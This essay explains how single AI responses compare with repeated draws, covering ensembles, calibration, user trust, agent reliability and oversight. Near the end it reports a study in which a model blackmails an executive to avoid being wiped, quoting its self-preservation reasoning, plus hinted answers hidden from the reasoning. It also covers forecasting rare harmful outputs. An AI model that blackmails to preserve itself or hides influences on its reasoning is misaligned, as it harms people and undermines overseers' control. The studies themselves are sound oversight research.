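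Repeated draws from one model share the same weights and prompt, so they provide no separate information. If a model states a well-calibrated 80% in ten fresh conversations, the right figure is still 80%. Multiplying the 4-to-1 odds as if each draw were new evidence would give 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A figure somewhat above 80% might be justified if each draw involved its own web search and found different evidence.

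Different language models learn from overlapping text, so the information behind their answers is partly shared. The models may also be overconfident, in which case moving their average probability closer to 0 or 1 can make the overconfidence worse.

### Calibrated ensembles with miscalibrated members

An ensemble can be calibrated even if its members aren't. Suppose the two forecasters have the same evidence as before but overstate it, saying 94% or 6% instead of 80% or 20%. Each is overconfident, since events they forecast at 94% happen only 80% of the time. But their average is 94% when both pieces of evidence point to yes, 50% when they conflict and 6% when both point to no. These are the correct probabilities, because the members' overconfidence cancels the underconfidence that averaging introduces.

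Researchers saw both effects in image classifiers before language models became widespread. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reports tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Ensembles of calibrated networks were underconfident and needed a further correction, while ensembles of poorly calibrated networks still performed well. The paper recommends calibrating the ensemble's combined prediction instead of its members. However, if the members are overconfident and make the same errors, their average is overconfident too.

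### Model crowds as forecasters

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Many of the events had already happened when the models were trained, so a model's answer could come from its training data instead of a prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of questions settled before its training data ended and on 44% of those settled later.

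This contamination changed the comparison between models. On the first 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of ten larger commercial ones. On 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, the gap was only 8.9%.

Douven used those 94 questions to compare ways of combining the forecasts. Two of the methods used 160 earlier questions to set the models' weights. Lower Brier scores are better.

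| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression (learned weights) | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |

Both learned methods beat every individual model. Douven attributes this to differences between the models' errors. The weights in the logistic regression correlated at 0.48 with how independent a model's errors were and hardly at all with its accuracy. With only 15 models, though, the 0.48 correlation could plausibly be due to chance.

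The last row of the table suggests another explanation. The plain average did worse than answering 50% every time, so a method could improve on it greatly just by making the forecasts less extreme. Douven tested one simple formula that uses only the difference between two models' forecasts and can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, and it scored 0.243. Less extreme forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression ranked a true statement above a false one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. But there is only weak evidence that the crowd knew much about these events.

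Douven also tried averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. This method combines forecasts of 99% and 50% into 91%, whereas the plain average is 74.5%. The ten commercial models' forecasts were already overconfident, and on the 94 questions this method worsened the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.360.

### Three models against 25

A small ensemble may do as well as a large one if its members are well chosen. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) had 25 models answer 350 questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and planning. They converted the written reasoning into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, sorted the models into three groups by how similar their reasoning was, and took the most typical model from each: Qwen-2.5-72B, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4.

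The researchers then tested this trio on two sets of 100 forecasting questions, all settled after the models' training data ended. On the yes-or-no set, the trio got 81 right and a vote of all 25 models got 80. On the other set, which gives partial credit for lists and rankings, the trio scored 0.302 and the full vote 0.296. The trio cost about a fifth as much as the full vote.

These leads are too small to show that the trio is better. Many votes on the second set ended in ties, and changing the tie-breaking rule could move the trio's score by 0.052, almost nine times its lead. Grouping the models differently produced a trio that did better on the yes-or-no questions (83 right) but worse on the other set (0.270). The chosen trio beat about 83% of random trios on each set, so its members may have been good choices, but about one random trio in six did at least as well. The result is better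 evidence that most of the 25 votes were redundant than that the trio is better.

A group of 12 models chosen for dissimilar reasoning scored worse on the second set than 947 of 1,000 random groups of the same size. One possible reason is that some models reason in unusual ways because they are bad at the task. The result doesn't contradict Davis-Stober and colleagues' finding, which concerns differences in judgments and takes accuracy into account.

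### Groups that deliberate

Models can also exchange arguments before anyone combines their answers. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in a simulated chat room. In one study, the models estimated how many plastic discs were in the jar shown in each of 14 photographs. Each model first answered alone, and then the three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to reach a consensus.

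The average of a group's three opening estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the group's consensus after discussion by a factor of about 2.5. Seeing the others' estimates without discussion helped less. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing measurable from discussion, whichever model it was. The same contrast between mixed groups and copies appeared when the models reviewed papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, although the test of copies covered only 20 papers.

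Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that discussion between copies has little value. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of estimates within a team by 93% but left the error that the copies shared almost unchanged. Copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved just as much. Near-unanimous agreement after such a debate isn't a sign that the answer is right.

Even mixed groups often did worse than their best member. Gemini alone was more accurate than the mixed groups' consensus at estimating the discs and at forecasting the 2026 football World Cup, where the mixed groups did about as well as a real-money betting market. In the paper reviews, however, Claude did best and Gemini did worse than the mixed groups.

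An ensemble is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best. Chetlapalli and colleagues tested the alternative of using whichever model had the best record on earlier questions. This method got 79 of the yes-or-no questions right and scored 0.265 on the other set, in both cases slightly below the vote of all 25 models.

### One member's answer

An ensemble and its members can differ in calibration. In the example of the overconfident forecasters, an average forecast of 94% comes true 94% of the time, but a user who gets a 94% forecast from only one forecaster should expect it to come true 80% of the time. If the forecasters are calibrated instead, their average is underconfident, but an 80% forecast from either one comes true 80% of the time.

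Votes raise the same problem. Suppose ten models answer each question once, their votes always split 60/30/10, and the split is fully calibrated. A model picked at random is then right 46% of the time, the same as a single draw from one calibrated model. But users choose a particular model, not a random one. If the same six models always give the most common answer, each of them is right 60% of the time. If one model always casts the lone vote, it is right only 10% of the time. The ensemble's calibration is the same whether one model always casts the lone vote or the models take turns.

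Members of an ensemble also have different weights. If the ensemble favours KVOS-TV, a member that answered KOMO-TV may contain no information pointing to KVOS-TV. An ensemble can therefore be accurate and well calibrated while a particular member contains very little relevant information, so the psychologists' doubt about individuals applies in full.

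## What users and overseers can infer from one response

Someone who asks a chatbot a question is in much the same position as someone who hears from one member of a crowd. Suppose 100,000 people ask which station *To Serve and Protect* debuted on. About 60,000 get the answer KVOS-TV, 30,000 get KOMO-TV and 10,000 get KING-TV, all without a hedge. Together, these answers match the model's answer distribution almost exactly, but each person sees only one of them, and nobody pools them as Galton pooled the guesses about the ox.

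The company could give everyone the top answer instead. If the model is fully calibrated and splits its draws this way on 100 questions, users would all be right on 60 questions and all wrong on the other 40. With single draws, users are right only 46% of the time, but on every question at least a tenth of them get the right answer. Two users who compare their single draws also have a 54% chance of seeing different answers, whereas users who all get the top answer can't detect the model's uncertainty by comparing responses.

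### Acting, checking or asking again

A user who gets a response can act on it, check it elsewhere or ask again. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that settles the matter. Acting without a check costs (1 − p) × L on average, so checking is better when

(1 − p) × L > c

Asking again is worthwhile only if the second response could change what the user does, and if the benefit, on average, outweighs the time and money spent asking.

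Suppose a journalist needs a date for an article and knows how the model handles such questions. It always gives the right date on 70% of them. On the other 30%, it gives the right date half the time and one particular wrong date the other half, so a single response is right 85% of the time. Looking the date up takes five minutes, and asking again in a fresh conversation takes half a minute. If the journalist asks twice, the two dates differ 15% of the time, and both responses give the same wrong date 7.5% of the time. The table shows the average time for each approach in minutes.

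| Cost of printing a wrong date | Use the first response | Ask twice, look it up if the dates differ | Look it up straight away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | **1.5** | 2.0 | 5 |
| 40 minutes | 6 | **4.25** | 5 |
| 200 minutes | 30 | 16.25 | **5** |

Asking the model the same question again is the best choice only when the stakes are moderate, because low stakes don't justify even an extra half minute, and two matching responses aren't reassuring enough when the stakes are high.

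The result also depends on how the model makes mistakes. Suppose it always gives the right date on 85% of questions and repeats a single wrong date on each of the others. One response is still right 85% of the time, but a second response never differs from the first. With 40 minutes at stake, asking twice now loses 6.5 minutes on average, and the journalist should look the date up. Althoubi's tests showed that reasoning models often repeat their mistakes.

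Few users know any of this about the model they are using. They have to estimate p from the text of the response.

### How well readers judge a response

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a GPT-4o model answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations.

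The researchers compared readers' estimates with the models' own probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". The models' probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

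Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This is partly because the questions were chosen to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants had little reason to expect such hard questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and opened with a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Readers gave lower estimates when the wording was less sure. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, though the extra text didn't help them spot errors. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But readers' own answers to the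 multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them didn't know enough to correct the model.

In the multiple-choice tests, readers always saw the model's most likely answer. A reader who sees a randomly sampled answer has a harder task, because the explanation may support one the model usually doesn't give.

Wrong answers from more recent models still aren't easy to spot. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Participants rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

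Some participants also saw a label of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Answers labeled high confidence averaged 3.77, and those labeled low confidence averaged 3.62. The arbitrary label therefore influenced readers about as much as the answer's correctness did. The experiment used only one wrong answer per topic, so the exact figures could easily differ for other questions.

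A percentage is still ambiguous. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Reporting how many of a chatbot's sampled answers agreed would probably cause similar confusion.

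Displays of uncertainty can also make people less confident in their own final answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), two of three kinds of display had this effect, although all three left people's confidence in the model's responses about the same.

### Showing readers more than one response

Readers can learn from disagreement when they see it. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. People who read conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable, but they did better on questions about what they had read. The benefit was greatest with two passages.

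Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, compared showing one GPT-4 response with showing ten. They found no significant effect on trust, but with 19 participants they could have detected only a large one. In interviews, several participants said they used agreement between the responses as a check. One said that if the main answer were always the same, they "wouldn't even check Google".

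Treating the most common answer as correct would be a mistake on questions where the model tends to be wrong. One of the questions was a puzzle about three women, in which Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers. Both have brothers, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. In one set of ten responses, eight began by naming Keira. A reader of all ten could see that the model was unsure, but the most common answer was wrong.

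Reading many responses is also tiring. A participant in *RELIC* (2023) planned to trust the model if three responses agreed, and couldn't compare more than three. When a fully calibrated model gives three different answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, three matching responses are right only about 56% of the time. Matching responses are better evidence for a user who doesn't know these percentages, because they suggest that the model strongly favours one answer.

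Most products leave this comparison to the user. In 2024, Swoopes and colleagues noted that chatbots typically gave one response, although Google's Bard could return three. Developers can draw many responses themselves, and with GPT-6 Astra they have to, because it doesn't provide token probabilities.

A product could also draw many responses internally and show only the most common one. With 40 draws per question, about 98,000 of the 100,000 people would see KVOS-TV. A user who asked twice would get the same station 96% of the time, whereas two single draws from the model agree 46% of the time. Unless users know whether a product does this, they can't tell how much they can infer about the model's uncertainty from a repeated answer.

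### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Overseers face the same problem when they score one run per task or review one transcript. Many of them now oversee *agents*, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of tasks in a test that runs each task once:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on each task | 100% on four fifths of tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% on every task |
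| Average success, one run per task | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds five times out of five | 80% | 33% |
| Succeeds at least once in five | 80% | Nearly 100% |

If μ is an agent's chance of success on a task, its usual score is the average of μ over all tasks. Its pass^k score, the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts at a task, is the average of μᵏ. When k is greater than 1, the two scores are equal only if each task is one the agent always completes or never completes.

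Agent B is better for someone who can tell good results from bad and rerun the agent after a bad one. Agent A is better for a company that repeats the same tasks daily without checking the results, because the company can find out which tasks Agent A handles and give it only those. As with the even and patchy models, telling the agents apart requires running each task a second time.

An agent's average accuracy also doesn't show how much human review it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. After each audit, a policy either accepted the agent's verdict or sent the case to a clinician. The study looked for the cheapest policy that would reach a set level of reliability, then tested it on new cases. GPT-5.4 on its own was right on 72.8% of the cases, and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians had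 to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

One likely reason is that the policy could pick out Sonnet 5's errors more easily. The comparison covers only one kind of work and one kind of policy, so the order could differ with others. But an overseer who saw only the two accuracy figures would have expected the systems to need about the same amount of review.

### Looking for rare behaviour

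Some failures are so harmful that even a very low rate matters, and a few runs per task will almost never reveal them. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, then

chance of seeing it at least once in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, the overseer needs about 30,000:

| Runs | Chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour |
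|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A developer who sees nothing in 1,000 runs has learned little about a behaviour that occurs in about one run in 10,000. If customers then run the model a million times under the same conditions, the behaviour will occur about 100 times. Even 30,000 runs without it would show only that the rate is probably below one in 10,000, not that it is zero. This inference assumes that the overseer recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs.

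Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from smaller tests. Two prompts may both lead to refusals in a test, but one might produce a harmful response once in 100 tries and the other once in a million. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. If users send n prompts once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

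chance of at least one harmful response = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Much of the risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to produce the unwanted response, and a small test probably won't include them. But the highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. In an invented example, the highest is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so the exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 10⁻², or 1%, among 10,000 prompts and 10% among 100,000. The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

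One forecasting test used Claude models from 2024 and prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute from token probabilities without sampling any responses. In a smaller test, they sampled responses, usually 100 per prompt. Their predictions in that test of whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

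The method is useful because it gets information from responses that all look safe. But it requires many prompts and either token probabilities or repeated draws, so an overseer with one transcript can't use it. Jones and colleagues also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Their forecasts cover at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, while deployed models can receive billions.

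### Explaining a transcript

A single transcript of a rare behaviour may give the wrong impression of its cause. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied an invented scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. In some runs, the model blackmails the executive after writing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reviewer would naturally take that sentence to state the motive.

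To find out whether such sentences affect the outcome, Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning:

1. Cut the transcript just before the sentence.
2. Have the model continue from that point 100 times.
3. Pick the continuations that leave out the idea in the sentence, and compare their outcomes with those of runs that include it.

After a sentence is cut, its idea often reappears later in the model's text, which would make the sentence look less important than it is. The researchers therefore kept cutting and resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the text.

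The test used 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four open reasoning models. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to get rid of, and removing them made almost no difference to how often the models blackmailed. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The self-preservation sentences therefore look more like justifications than causes of the blackmail.

Macar and colleagues don't claim to rule out a role for self-preservation, because a model's internal computation may differ from what it writes. They also tested only one blackmail scenario. But their results are a good reason not to infer a motive from one quoted sentence, however explicit.

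Another of their experiments shows that careful reading may not be enough. They used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose a transcript that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the start of the transcript into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times.

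The model reached the hinted answer more often as more of the transcript was pasted in. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seemed to influence many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Nobody could notice this from one transcript, because each step looks reasonable and nothing shows where a second thought is missing.

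Resampling every sentence 100 times takes a lot of computing power, so Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. An overseer could still use it on the few transcripts that lead to a serious decision, such as whether to retrain a model.

### When one response is enough

If a model gives the same answer to a question 99% of the time, a user who has seen one response has very probably seen that answer. This is common on factual questions, as Kirchhof and colleagues found with Llama 3.3. A single response doesn't show whether the model is this consistent, but a developer can test for it in advance on a narrow task. If a model that sorts customer emails almost always puts the same email in the same category, and tests against human labels show that the categories are right, the company has little reason to sort each email twice.

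One transcript can also prove that a model is capable of a behavior. If a single run ends in blackmail, the model can produce blackmail under those conditions, even if the overseer can't yet say how often or why. But the overseer can't rule out blackmail from one run in which it doesn't occur.

A user who can check an answer doesn't need to know how often the model would give it. If a model solves an equation, the user can test the solution by putting it back into the equation, even if the other 99 draws would have been wrong. Checking a station's name takes longer, but a reliable broadcasting archive would answer our KOMO-TV user's question better than another 100 draws. Each check covers only one answer, so a user who asks the model to solve another equation has to check that solution too.
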